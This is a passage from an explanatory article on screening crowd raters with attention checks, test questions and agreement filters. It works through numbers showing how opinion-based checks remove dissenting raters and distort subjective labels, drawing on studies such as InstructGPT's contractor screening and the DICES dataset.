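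Prolific warns of evidence that checks change how people behave in a study, and Pew Research Center mentions findings that they can lower the quality of later answers. A person who has just seen a trick question may start looking for tricks in ordinary ones. This is another reason to use a few plain checks rather than many clever ones.

### Running test questions on a platform

Test questions look like ordinary items, so raters cannot save effort by reading only the checks. Appen offers test questions both in an opening quiz, which raters must pass to enter the job, and among the ordinary items, to monitor the raters who passed.

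The requester chooses real items from the dataset, enters the correct answer to each and writes a reason for it. An item can have more than one correct answer, which helps with borderline cases. The requester then sets a minimum accuracy. According to Appen's description of the settings, the platform removes a rater who falls below it at any time and disregards all of their answers. It treats people who work too fast less harshly, because it keeps their earlier answers.

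The quiz alone is not enough, since people can concentrate for ten questions and then stop. *Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates* (2026) makes the same point about surveys that screen people only at the start, although an item's position mattered little in five surveys with 15,159 respondents. People have more opportunity to lose interest in a rating job with hundreds of similar items than in a survey.

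By default, Appen puts one test question on each page. If a page has five items and the requester pays the same for tests as for other items, a fifth of the budget goes to questions whose answers are already known. Raters who have answered all the available test questions have to stop, unless the requester changes a setting. At one test in every five items, a requester who wants each rater to judge 200 ordinary items therefore needs 50 tests. Reused test questions can become known among raters, so Appen lets requesters hide the answers, but raters then cannot learn from their mistakes.

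Some test questions will be faulty. Appen shows the requester what share of raters missed each question and what share contested it as unfair or incorrect, along with any reasons they gave. The requester can then correct the answer or switch the question off. Appen recalculates the scores, and raters who lost access because of that question can return. A requester should check these figures within the first hours of a job, before a faulty question removes many raters.

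### Testing the part that has an answer

*Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo, Gretz and colleagues, 2019) shows how to use test questions on a subjective task without testing opinions. The researchers collected about 6,300 short arguments on topics such as compulsory flu vaccination and asked raters whether they would recommend that a friend use each one in a speech, regardless of their own view of the topic. That question has no correct answer, so raters first had to say whether the argument was for or against the topic, and the researchers based the tests on this easier question.

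At least a fifth of each rater's judgements were tests. Raters saw an alert when they failed one, and the researchers excluded everyone who failed 20% or more. They also excluded raters who agreed too little with others about which side an argument was on, and those who recommended at least 80% of the arguments. Between 15 and 17 people had judged each argument. After the exclusions, and after dropping arguments with fewer than seven judgements left, the remaining arguments had an average of 11.4 judgements each.

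The remaining raters agreed strongly on which side an argument took (average kappa 0.69) but very little on its quality (0.1). Toledo and colleagues reasonably take the first figure as evidence that raters had read the arguments carefully, so careless clicking is unlikely to explain the disagreement about quality. If they had tested raters on quality instead, a similar threshold could have removed many people who were reading.

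### Showing raters their mistakes

A platform can use test questions to teach raters as well as to remove them. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues tried this in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, on a task where raters drew boxes around all the faces in a photograph. They scored each box from 0 to 100 by how closely it overlapped the correct one, and gave a 0 for any face the rater missed. After a test photograph, raters saw the correct boxes next to their own, along with the number of faces they had missed.

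This raised average accuracy from 73.7 to 75.5. Hettiachchi and colleagues also tried four alternatives, which were paying more for photographs with more faces, paying a bonus afterwards, splitting photographs into smaller jobs and having raters build on each other's work. All four produced lower averages than the ordinary task. They then improved the feedback version by testing raters before and during the work and adding warnings and bonuses that depended on accuracy. The best design was about 7% more accurate than the ordinary task. All the raters had already qualified for this kind of work, so the gain did not come simply from removing people who couldn't or wouldn't do it.

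Hettiachchi and colleagues cite an experiment on judging search results in which showing raters the answers to test questions worked best when each possible answer came up equally often. If nine out of ten test questions have the answer "irrelevant", raters may learn to expect that answer.

Outlining faces is a skill with a correct result. The same feedback would suit a question like Toledo and colleagues' about whether an argument is for or against something equally well. But on a matter of opinion, the feedback would teach raters to repeat the requester's view.

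### How many failures should count

Honest people sometimes fail checks, so the rule for removing people matters as much as the checks. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 participants click at random, and the other 850 read carefully but fail 5% of checks. That 5% is plausible, since Faunalytics' *Data quality assurance plan* cites a TurkPrime test in which 95% of genuine respondents passed a check, compared with 8% of people farming surveys for money.

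Each rater gets three checks with five options each, which gives a random clicker a one-in-five chance of passing any one of them. If a single failure is enough for removal:

honest raters lost = 850 × (1 − 0.95³) ≈ 121

clickers caught = 150 × (1 − 0.2³) ≈ 149

If removal takes two failures:

honest raters lost = 850 × (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³) ≈ 6

clickers caught = 150 × (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³) ≈ 134

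The stricter rule catches 15 more clickers but excludes another 115 honest raters. The lenient rule leaves about 16 clickers among roughly 860 raters, less than 2%, which most requesters could accept.

Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) used the lenient rule in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, a study of how different communities judge signs of distress in Reddit posts. Each set of 30 posts contained three items that told raters which label to choose, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two. A practice round also compared raters' views of distress with reference labels, which tests opinion as well as attention.

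Real careless raters are harder to catch than random clickers. Many of them read a little, and a plain instruction is short enough to notice at a glance. Experienced survey takers may know how to pass checks without reading everything, as Prolific points out. Most of the bogus respondents in Pew Research Center's study passed its attention check. If each of the 150 careless raters has a 60% chance of passing any one check, the results change considerably:

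| Rule | Honest raters lost (of 850) | Random clickers caught (of 150) | Careless raters caught if they pass 60% of checks (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three checks, one failure | 121 | 149 | 118 |
| Three checks, two failures | 6 | 134 | 53 |
| Six checks, two failures | 28 | 150 | 115 |

Three checks with removal after two failures now miss nearly two-thirds of the careless raters. Doubling the checks to six is a much better remedy than removing people after one failure, because it catches almost as many careless raters and removes fewer than a quarter as many honest ones.

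The calculation assumes that the checks are independent, but careless people often follow a pattern. Kay notes that many give the same answer over and over, or alternate between two similar ones. If the right answer to all three checks is "strongly agree", someone who always chooses "strongly agree" passes every time. Giving each check a different right answer takes no extra work, and the same person can then pass at most one, so they always fail the two-failure rule.

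A random clicker has a one-in-two chance of passing a check based on an absurd statement, because Prolific's rules pass anyone who answers on the correct side of a scale with no middle option. With three such statements, the two-failure rule would catch only 75 of the 150 clickers. Plain instructions with five or more options catch more clickers per question.

### Accuracy thresholds

The same arithmetic applies to test questions with a percentage threshold. A limit of 20% failures can be very strict for a rater who has answered only a few tests. The table assumes that attentive raters fail 5% of tests and that the question has two possible answers, as in Toledo and colleagues' for-or-against question, so raters who click at random fail half.

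| Tests answered | Failures that reach 20% | Attentive raters removed | Random clickers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 23% | 97% |
| 10 | 2 | 9% | 99% |
| 20 | 4 | 2% | over 99% |

With five tests, the results also depend on whether the platform removes raters who fail "20% or more" or "more than 20%". The second wording allows one failure, which reduces the share of attentive raters removed from 23% to about 2% and the share of clickers removed from 97% to 81%. A platform that applies the limit after every test will remove more attentive people than the table suggests, because a single early failure can be enough to remove them. A requester should therefore wait for at least ten tests, and preferably 20, before removing anyone.

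A rater has to answer many items to reach 20 tests if only a small share of the items are tests. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb for tasks such as estimating prices: the number of tests should be the square root of the number of answers a rater gives. Someone who gives 100 answers would get ten tests under this rule and at least 20 under Toledo and colleagues' scheme. For short jobs, most of the screening has to happen in the entry quiz.

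### What happened in a randomised trial

For *Quality control questions on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk)*, Agley, Xiao and colleagues (2021) paid 1,100 workers for completing questionnaires on drinking, depression and anxiety. They randomly assigned workers to one of four groups with different checks at the start, and anyone who failed a check could not continue and was not paid.

The first group had no checks. The second had to choose the US emergency number and the American name for an aubergine, two questions meant to expose bots and people pretending to be in the United States. The third was asked about visiting or doing business with Latveria, a country that exists only in Marvel comics, and was given two questions whose text included instructions on how to answer. One of these appeared to ask for a favourite colour but told people to tick every colour on the list. The fourth group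 had all of these checks.

The location checks removed 55 people (16%) from the second group, the attention and honesty checks removed 189 (41%) from the third, and all the checks together removed 210 (43%) from the fourth. These percentages exclude people who dropped out for other reasons. People who passed the stricter checks also reported fewer problems. The average score on the depression questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 27, was 10.2 without checks, 8.5 with the location checks, 7.2 with the attention and honesty checks, and 7.1 with all of them. The drop of about three points is more than half the width of a severity category. Scores for drinking and anxiety fell as well.

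Random assignment shows that the checks caused the difference, but not why. Agley and colleagues offer two explanations. Careless people and bots may have picked answers towards the high end of the scale, in which case removing them made the data more accurate. Or people who are depressed or drink heavily may be more likely to answer carelessly, in which case the checks removed real cases of depression and heavy drinking. The depression scores support the first explanation, because the checks moved their distribution closer to that of the US population, where most people score low and a few score high. Even with every check in place, though, the two distributions were still far apart.

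The checks also changed who was in the data. Hispanic respondents made up 19% of the group without checks, but 11% of the group with attention and honesty checks and 14% of the group with every screening measure. Some of the people removed may have lied about their background, and others may have found the long instructions harder to read, but the trial cannot separate these possibilities. A requester collecting opinions should compare the demographics of people who pass and fail, and look for a simpler check if one group fails much more often.

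The trial does not necessarily contradict Lundmark and colleagues' finding that hidden instructions did not identify inattentive people. It also used the Latveria question, drew its participants from a different source, and measured average scores instead of reactions to an experiment. A check can change an average a great deal by removing a particular kind of person, whether or not that person was reading. *On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* notes that researchers have had little guidance on when it is valid to exclude people who fail. The safest course is to report results both with and without them.

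Removing raters who fail checks can't fix the data when most of the pool is careless. Kay gave people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Anyone paying attention should agree with one and disagree with the other. On Mechanical Turk in 2024, more than 96% of the pairs had a positive correlation, which means that people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite. Excluding people who failed at least two of four plain instructions did not solve the problem, and neither did screening for speed or repeated answers, or recruiting only workers with high approval rates. On Connect and Prolific, most of the pairs had a negative correlation, as they should, even without screening. A requester with data like the Mechanical Turk sample would benefit far more from moving to another source of raters than from adding another check.

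## When the test questions encode the requester's opinions

A test question shows whether a rater has read an item only if everyone who reads the item would give the same answer. When the question is a matter of opinion, attentive raters give different answers, but the requester has fixed one as correct. The comment "Shush sweetie, the adults are talking" comes from a dataset of 100,000 Wikipedia comments, each scored for toxicity by ten raters. Balayn and Bozzon (2019) report in *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* that five raters put the comment on the toxic side of the scale, three called it neutral and two put it on the healthy side.

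If a requester used this comment as a test question with the answer "toxic", half of these ten people would fail it. The scale described the most toxic comments as ones very likely to make the rater leave a discussion, so the requester would be marking people wrong about their own reactions. Raters for this dataset were screened with ten gold questions and consistency checks. Those questions would be a fair test if the comments were obviously abusive or obviously friendly, rather than divisive like this one.

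Opinion-based test questions distort results by removing raters who don't share the requester's view. If the remaining raters see the "right" answers, they also learn to give those answers.

### Selecting raters who share the requester's view

Suppose 1,000 attentive raters want to judge whether texts are offensive. Of these, 600 think much as the requester does and give the requester's answer to a test question 90% of the time. The other 400 see things differently and give it 60% of the time. To enter the job, a rater has to match the requester on at least seven of ten test questions. If *p* is the chance of a match on each question, the chance of passing is the sum, for *k* from 7 to 10, of

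C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*)

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of ten. This gives:

first group: 98.7% pass, or 592 of 600

second group: 38.2% pass, or 153 of 400

The quiz removes 255 raters, even though all of them were reading, and the second group's share falls from 40% to about 21% (153 of 745).

The raters who passed then judge a new text, which 80% of the first group and 30% of the second would call offensive:

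without the quiz: 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%

with the quiz: 0.79 × 80% + 0.21 × 30% ≈ 70%

The quiz also raises agreement between raters. Two raters picked at random from the original 1,000 would give the same answer about this text 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 58% (0.7² + 0.3²) for two who passed the quiz. A requester who noticed the increase would probably conclude that the quiz had improved the data, although nobody is reading more carefully.

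The quiz catches people who don't read. On questions with two options, someone who guesses at random passes only 17% of the time. Ten clear-cut questions would catch just as many guessers, because a random guess matches any fixed answer half of the time. Attentive raters who slip on 5% of clear-cut questions would pass 99.9% of the time. In this example, testing opinions therefore removes a quarter of the attentive raters without catching any more guessers.

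Changing the pass mark doesn't solve the problem:

| Pass mark | Coin-flippers who pass | First group who pass | Second group who pass | Second group's share of attentive raters left | Estimate for the text (60% without the quiz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 38% | 99.8% | 63% | 30% | 65% |
| 7 of 10 | 17% | 98.7% | 38% | 21% | 70% |
| 8 of 10 | 5% | 93% | 17% | 11% | 75% |
| 9 of 10 | 1% | 74% | 5% | 4% | 78% |

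A pass mark of nine excludes nearly all the coin-flippers, but also nearly everyone in the second group. A longer quiz has a similar effect. If the pass mark stays at 70% but the quiz grows to 20 questions, the second group's pass rate falls from 38% to 25%. Adding clear-cut questions makes attentive raters less likely to fail because of an occasional mistake, but adding opinion-based ones only measures more precisely how far a rater agrees with the requester.

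The quiz does more harm the further apart the groups' opinions are. If the second group matched the requester 80% of the time instead of 60%, 88% of them would pass a ten-question quiz that requires seven matching answers, and the estimate for the text would rise only from 60% to 61%. But a requester can't know the size of the gap in advance, because the task is meant to find out what people think.

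Shrinking a group also makes its views harder to measure. If five raters judge each text, the quiz raises the share of texts with no rater from the second group from about 8% to about 32%. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical method for separating spam from real disagreement and simulates this problem. The method needed more ratings per item to estimate a minority's opinion when the minority was smaller. Its estimates also became less accurate as spam increased, so abandoning screening altogether would harm minority raters too.

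### Teaching raters the expected answer

Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* advises requesters to tell raters who miss a test question why the expected answer is correct and the others are not. This is good advice if the task has rules. But when raters are giving opinions, a rater who found a comment harmless gets an argument that it is toxic from someone who can remove them from the job. The rater then has good reason to call similar comments toxic, even if they still find them harmless.

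Raters learn from the answers they see. *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) describes five versions of a task in which Mechanical Turk workers sorted product search results into four categories. For the query "iphone", an actual iPhone was "matching" and an iPhone case was "not matching". In every version, raters who got a test question wrong saw the correct answer and the reason for it. The instructions, pay and products were also the same, and only the mix of correct answers to the test questions varied.

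In the version where 8% of the test answers were "not matching", raters recognised 70% of the products that really were "not matching". This figure rose with each increase in the share of "not matching" test answers, reaching 83% when that share was 84%. Raters apparently learned which answer to expect. Part of the difference may come from who stayed in each version, because the pass rate for the entry training ranged from 72% to 93% across versions.

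The experiment shows that feedback can shift answers, but it did not test a matter of opinion, since raters judged whether a phone case matched a query. The effect could be stronger on a subjective task, where raters have no rule to check the feedback against. Le and colleagues also expected many workers to read the instructions only after making a mistake, so the test answers would define the task for those workers.

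An experiment with AI suggestions gives some idea of how easily people adopt a suggested answer on a subjective task. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), raters read excerpts from conversations about vaccination in New York and chose the themes that applied. Of the themes GPT-4 had picked for the same excerpts, 40% were also chosen by at least three of five raters working without help. When raters could see GPT-4's choices, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The share chosen by all five raters rose from 8% to as much as 38%. The number of excerpts given one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

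These raters saw a suggestion for the item they were rating. Feedback on a test question concerns an item the rater has already answered, so it could be less influential. But a rater who ignores the feedback may fail the next test and lose the job.

Some raters try to guess the expected answer even when they get no feedback. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, describes workers in poorer countries who suppress their own cultural views and guess what the requester wants because they fear losing their pay. Hiding the answers to test questions would stop raters from learning the expected answers directly, but raters who know that the requester is grading their opinions would still have a reason to guess.

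### Why requesters may not notice

A requester who writes a test question usually knows only their own answer to it, and may not realise that this answer is an opinion. They can easily put other people's disagreement down to carelessness. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Kapania and colleagues (2023) on how people who build machine-learning systems think about differences between raters. These practitioners could not tell minority opinions from "noise", meaning answers that departed from the instructions. They tended to treat diversity among raters as bias to correct, and blamed it on poor work or even a poor work ethic.

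Fleisig and colleagues trace part of the confusion to two meanings of "bias". In everyday language it means prejudice, but in statistics a rater is biased if their answers lie far from the average and the average is treated as the truth. A rater who belongs to the group a post attacks may answer far from the average because they understand the post better than the other raters do, in which case the average answer may be the prejudiced one.

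Examining individual answers can help separate mistakes from valid views. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024), an expert reviewed minority labels in two datasets, one of them about sexism, and counted a label as a valid view if there was a reasonable explanation for it. Most of them met that standard. It is a generous one, since an inventive reader can find a reason for almost any label, and a random click will sometimes be defensible. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that most minority answers are mistakes.

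A requester can't detect this problem from agreement statistics, because they improve when dissenters leave. Detailed criteria alone also raised agreement in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, so Munir and colleagues go too far when they argue that high agreement requires removing the raters or labels that diverge. A requester who has introduced both new instructions and an opinion-based quiz can't tell from the agreement score which of the two raised it.

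### Screening by agreement with researchers

OpenAI used agreement with its own researchers to choose the people who helped to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the selection of these contractors, whom OpenAI found through the freelance site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. The researchers labelled prompts and AI-written texts as sensitive if they could provoke strong negative feelings, for instance because they were toxic, sexual or political, and measured how often each candidate agreed with these labels. Candidates also ranked several AI-written answers to a prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. Both tests had a soft cut-off of 75% agreement. In a third test, the researchers assessed the responses that candidates wrote to sensitive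 prompts.

OpenAI's reason was that contractors would handle a wide range of prompts, some of them sensitive, and it wanted people who could spot and respond to such material well. Spotting sensitive material is partly a skill that a company can reasonably test for, but ranking answers by overall quality depends more on taste. Someone who prefers short answers to thorough ones could read everything carefully and still fall below 75%.

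The selected contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, and then used those predictions to train InstructGPT. If the screening kept out people with unusual preferences, those preferences had little chance of influencing InstructGPT.

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers gave Scale AI about 100 comparisons that they had judged themselves, to show its workers what they wanted. They acknowledged that such comparisons have no unambiguous right answer, and that low agreement made quality control harder. They also warned against using the same workers to train and evaluate a model, because a good result would show only that the model had learned what those people liked. The warning applies even more if the requester chose the workers because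 they agreed with the requester.

Screening of this kind continued after InstructGPT. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of research on training models with human feedback, lists two standard criteria for screening raters, agreement with each other and agreement with experts. The second is used to keep only people who agree closely with the experts. The survey also notes that agreement can remain low after screening, even between researchers and the raters they chose.

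### A crowd that disagreed with the experts

Google Research took a different approach for a dataset on chatbot safety, described in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wanted to compare the views of different groups, so they recruited 123 people in the United States across three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. These raters all judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something unsafe. They read up to five turns of each conversation and answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply, on subjects such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation.

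They removed 19 raters after the work was finished. Their examples of low-quality work are spending suspiciously little time compared with other raters and giving every conversation the same label. The median time per conversation was 120 seconds. For each rater, they calculated the share of conversations that took less than 60, 40 and 30 seconds (a half, a third and a quarter of the median). They treated a high share as a sign of inattention, but they set no automatic cut-off and made the final decisions by hand, taking other behaviour into account.

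These criteria can misclassify raters, but they don't require a rater to hold a particular view of what is safe. Someone who honestly considers every conversation safe would look suspicious, so it makes sense to combine the pattern of answers with timing. Removal rates still differed between groups. The criteria removed 14 of the 61 men and 5 of the 62 women, and 6 of the 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latine raters. With so few people, chance may explain some of these gaps.

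The conversations also had labels from Google's trust and safety experts. One expert labelled each conversation and a pool of five checked the label. The experts and the majority of the crowd disagreed on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the experts saw something unsafe and the crowd did not, while the reverse happened in 4%. The crowd was more lenient even though a rater's overall verdict counted as "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any of the safety questions.

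Suppose Google had used the expert labels as test answers, drawing ten questions at random from the 350 conversations and setting a pass mark of seven. A rater who always sided with the crowd majority would have matched the experts on 66% of the conversations, and so would have had only a 54% chance of passing. In nearly nine in ten of the disagreements, only the experts considered the conversation unsafe, so the quiz would mostly have removed lenient raters. Those who remained would have rated the chatbot as less safe and agreed more with the experts.

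The experts may have been right in many of these cases. They write the guidelines for safety ratings, and answering some of the questions, such as whether a reply promotes a brand, is closer to applying a policy than to giving an opinion. A crowd may also miss a danger that a specialist recognises. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to distinguish sincere differences in belief from disagreement caused by rater error or bad task design. A quiz based on the experts' labels would have hidden the need for this work by removing many of the people who disagreed.

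### Testing whether raters apply a policy

A requester who wants raters to apply one policy consistently can fairly test whether they do, if the answers follow from instructions the raters have seen. Appen tells requesters to refer directly to the instructions when they write the reason for an answer, which is a simple way to check this. If the reason for calling an insult to landlords "not hateful" is that the policy doesn't list landlords, the question tests the policy. If the only possible reason is "this is obviously offensive", the question tests an opinion, or the policy has a gap that the requester should fill before anyone loses work over it.

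The wording of the question also matters. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues (2023) in which people judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. People were less likely to find a violation than to say the relevant features were present, perhaps because they were thinking of the consequences for the wearer. Raters who have to decide whether to enforce a rule could therefore fail test questions whose answers were written by someone describing the facts. Whoever writes the answers should work from the same question as the raters.

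OpenAI could defend its screening on similar grounds, since a company may want its model to follow the company's idea of a good answer. The resulting ratings measure how well the model meets that standard. They are weak evidence of what people generally prefer, so a requester who has screened raters for agreement with its policy should not report the results as public opinion.

### Clear-cut items and several accepted answers

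When the task is to collect opinions, the obvious remedy is to use only test questions on which no reasonable person would disagree. For a toxicity task, a violent threat and a polite thank-you note would probably both qualify. Fleisig and colleagues recommend this approach and cite de Marneffe and colleagues (2019), who used such items as controls. Appen likewise suggests that requesters skip items that are too subjective or difficult to make good test questions.

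The requester still has to decide which items are clear-cut, and the requester's sense of the obvious caused the problem in the first place. Raters can disagree surprisingly even on simple tasks. Fleisig and colleagues mention some who differed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". Clear-cut items are also easy, so passing shows that a rater is paying some attention, but not that they read subtle items carefully. A rater who skims for swear words and threats will pass, but will miss the sarcasm in a comment like "Shush sweetie".

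Another option is to accept more than one answer to a test question. In Appen's example, raters judge the sentiment of a tweet, and the requester accepts both "slightly positive" and "highly positive". Raters then don't fail just because they use the scale differently.

Accepting more than one answer also makes the test easier to pass by luck. On a five-point scale with one accepted answer, a random clicker has about a 0.1% chance of getting at least seven of ten questions right. With two accepted answers the chance is 5%, and with three it is 38%. On a yes-or-no question, accepting both answers would let every rater pass. The requester also still decides which answers to accept, so a rater who thinks the tweet is sarcastic, and therefore negative, fails as before.

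Complaints from raters can expose some bad questions. Appen automatically pauses a job when too many people miss and contest the test questions. This safeguard works best when most raters reject the requester's answer. In the example with 1,000 raters, only 22% of attentive raters would miss an average test question, so the questions might seem reasonably good even while the quiz removed most of the second group.

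### Building or choosing items that people agree on

Requesters can also write test questions whose answers are hard to dispute. Bostan and colleagues made theirs for a collection of news headlines by taking real headlines with an unambiguous emotion and swapping some of the words. In "Djokovic happy to carry on cruising", for example, they could replace Djokovic with someone else and "happy" with another emotion. They made 1,100 questions for the first round of the task and 500 for the second, and required raters to get 95% right.

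The raters who passed still disagreed widely about ordinary headlines. Their kappa for the main emotion was 0.09, and the average overlap between two raters was 17%. This suggests that the test didn't select people with the same opinions, which should have produced more agreement. But some of the disagreement may not have been sincere. Raters had 15 emotions to choose from, including similar ones such as anger and annoyance, and someone could pass the test by looking for an emotion word without thinking about the headline.

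The pass mark was also strict. An attentive rater who makes mistakes on 5% of questions has a 26% chance of scoring below 95% on 20 test questions.

Requesters can use a pilot crowd, rather than their own judgement, to find clear items. Schroeder and colleagues had 15 people label 19 of the New York excerpts, then chose as test questions four combinations of excerpt and theme on which 13 or 14 of the 15 agreed. They mixed two of these into each rater's set of 20 excerpts. For a second set of conversations, from Boston, they piloted with 20 people and chose questions on which 15 to 18 agreed. Across the whole experiment, raters failed 11.6% of these checks.

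Honest disagreement could explain that entire figure. If 13 or 14 of 15 people agree on an answer, then 7% to 13% don't, and there is no reason to expect a new group of attentive raters to agree more often. Agreement on the Boston questions was even lower. Failing one such check is therefore weak evidence that a rater was inattentive.

A small pilot also overstates how clear the chosen items are. If one in five people would disagree with the usual answer to an item, there is still a 40% chance that at least 13 of 15 pilot raters will agree on it. A pilot with 50 people would weed out most items like this. Even then, everyone from a small group could disagree with an item that passes, since a group that makes up 5% of the pilot can't on its own bring agreement below 95%. It is best to include enough people from each relevant group to check that they agree too.

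### Mixing objective items into a subjective task

The requester can also add items that look like the rest of the task but have a correct answer by definition. In *Objective Assessment of Subjective Tasks in Crowdsourcing Applications* (Haralabopoulos, Tsikandilakis and colleagues, 2020), Mechanical Turk raters chose which of eight emotions best described a word. Most of the 456 ordinary words had no single correct answer. The researchers mixed in words that name an emotion outright, such as "joyful" and "angered", and judged raters only on those.

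They ran one version of the task without these objective words and three with increasing numbers of them. The version with the most had one for every ordinary word. They excluded anyone who made even one mistake on an objective word. This removed 3 of 61 raters in the version with the fewest, 11 of 63 in the middle version and 14 of 73 in the version with the most.

Haralabopoulos and colleagues compared this objective filter with one that removed raters who disagreed too often with the majority. The majority filter discarded more than 60% of the labels and left little variety in the emotions attached to each word. The objective filter discarded less than 40% and kept an average of more than two emotions per word.

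The evidence that filtering improved accuracy is weaker. The researchers measured accuracy by correlation with an established dictionary of words and emotions. Filtering raised the average correlation from 0.58 to 0.62 in the version with the most objective words and from 0.56 to 0.58 in the version with the fewest, but lowered it slightly in the middle version. A dictionary is also an imperfect standard for a task meant to record different reactions.

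Requiring a perfect score was too strict. Raters got about 99% of the objective words right, so many of those who failed had probably just made a careless mistake, and the people who did the most work had the most chances to make one.

With one objective word for every ordinary word, tests also take up half of the budget. They may also influence the other answers. Raters who saw no objective words chose trust and disgust more often for the ordinary words, while those who saw the most chose anger, anticipation and fear more often. The objective words covered all eight emotions in rotation, which may have reminded raters of options they would otherwise have neglected. Different people took part in each version, so the differences could also be due to chance. A requester can check for this effect by leaving the objective items out of a randomly chosen part of the pilot and comparing the answers.

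## Removing raters who disagree with the others

Good test questions take work to write, and many requesters instead score raters by how well their answers agree with everyone else's, then remove those with the lowest scores. This agreement filter needs only the data the requester already has. On a subjective task, though, people can score badly because they hold an unusual opinion, and how badly they score depends on the method.

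### Six raters and ten posts

Suppose six raters judge whether ten posts are hateful. Raters A and C call only posts 1 and 2 hateful. B also calls post 3 hateful, and D also calls post 4 hateful. Rater E reads just as carefully. E agrees that post 1, a threat, is hateful, but takes post 2 for swearing between friends and recognises posts 5 to 8 as hateful coded insults that the others missed. Rater F reads nothing and answers "not hateful" ten times because that is usually the answer. The requester wants to keep E and remove F.

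The simplest of the three common methods is *average pairwise kappa*. The requester calculates Cohen's kappa between a rater and each of the others, then takes the mean:

score of rater *i* = sum of κ(*i*, *j*) over all other raters *j* / number of other raters

E and B give the same answer on four of the ten posts. B calls 30% of the posts hateful and E calls 50% hateful, so they would agree by chance half the time (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5). Their kappa is (0.4 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = −0.2, and E's average over all five partners is −0.08. F's kappa with every partner is 0. This always happens when one rater's answers never vary and the other's do, because observed agreement then equals chance agreement. F therefore gets no credit for agreeing often, but E still has the lowest average kappa.

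Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, start from a model of how raters produce their answers. Each item has one true answer. With probability θ, a rater gives it. Otherwise the rater is spamming, and draws an answer from a personal pattern ξ that has nothing to do with the item, such as "always the first option" or "each option equally often". The chance that rater *j* gives answer *a* is therefore

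P(*a*) = θ_*j* × (1 if *a* is the true answer, otherwise 0) + (1 − θ_*j*) × ξ_*j*(*a*)

The requester knows neither the true answers nor the values of θ, so a program estimates them together. It starts from a random guess, then repeatedly uses how reliable each rater seems to estimate which answers are probably true, and uses those answers to update its estimate of each rater's reliability. Hovy and colleagues ran 50 rounds from each of 100 random starts and kept the run that fit the data best. A second version worked better. It also assumes that most raters either try or don't care, with few in between. Each rater's estimated θ is their competence score.

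When there are two possible answers and the true ones are treated as known, the best-fitting θ is the share of hateful posts that the rater calls hateful, minus the share of other posts that the rater calls hateful. If the result is negative, θ is zero. Posts 1 and 2 count as hateful here because at least four of the six raters say so. B scores 1 − 1/8 = 0.88, F scores 0 − 0 = 0, and E scores 1/2 − 4/8 = 0. MACE detects F, but it also gives E a zero because the model doesn't allow for someone who reads the posts and holds a different view.

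CrowdTruth is a set of measures designed for material that people can read in more than one way. Its worker quality score, as Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, define it, multiplies two kinds of agreement:

worker quality = agreement with other workers × agreement with the item's pooled answer

The first factor is the average agreement with each other rater on each shared item. On a question with a single choice, two raters score 1 if they gave the same answer and 0 if they didn't. The second factor compares the rater's answer with the sum of everyone else's answers to the item. With two options, if *s* of the other raters chose the same answer and *d* chose the other one, the similarity is

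*s* / √(*s*² + *d*²)

On post 3, four of the others agree with F and one does not, which gives 4/√17 = 0.97. On post 1, nobody agrees with F, which gives 0. Over the ten posts, F averages 0.81 on this factor and E averages 0.52.

Both factors are weighted averages. Items on which raters agree count for more than items on which they split, and agreement with a high-scoring rater counts for more than agreement with a low-scoring one. Because these weights depend on one another, the calculation starts with every weight at 1 and repeats until the scores settle. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) gives an example with 20 raters, 19 of whom choose the same label. The twentieth rater's quality score falls a lot, but would fall less for dissenting on an item that split the raters evenly. The weighting therefore helps raters on the losing side of a close vote but does little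 for a small minority, because an item on which only one rater in 20 dissents looks clear.

| Rater | Posts called hateful | Average agreement | Average kappa | MACE competence | CrowdTruth score, first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 82% | 0.49 | 1 | 0.79 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 74% | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| C | 1, 2 | 82% | 0.49 | 1 | 0.79 |
| D | 1, 2, 4 | 74% | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| E (attentive dissenter) | 1, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 46% | −0.08 | 0 | 0.24 |
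| F (always "not hateful") | none | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |

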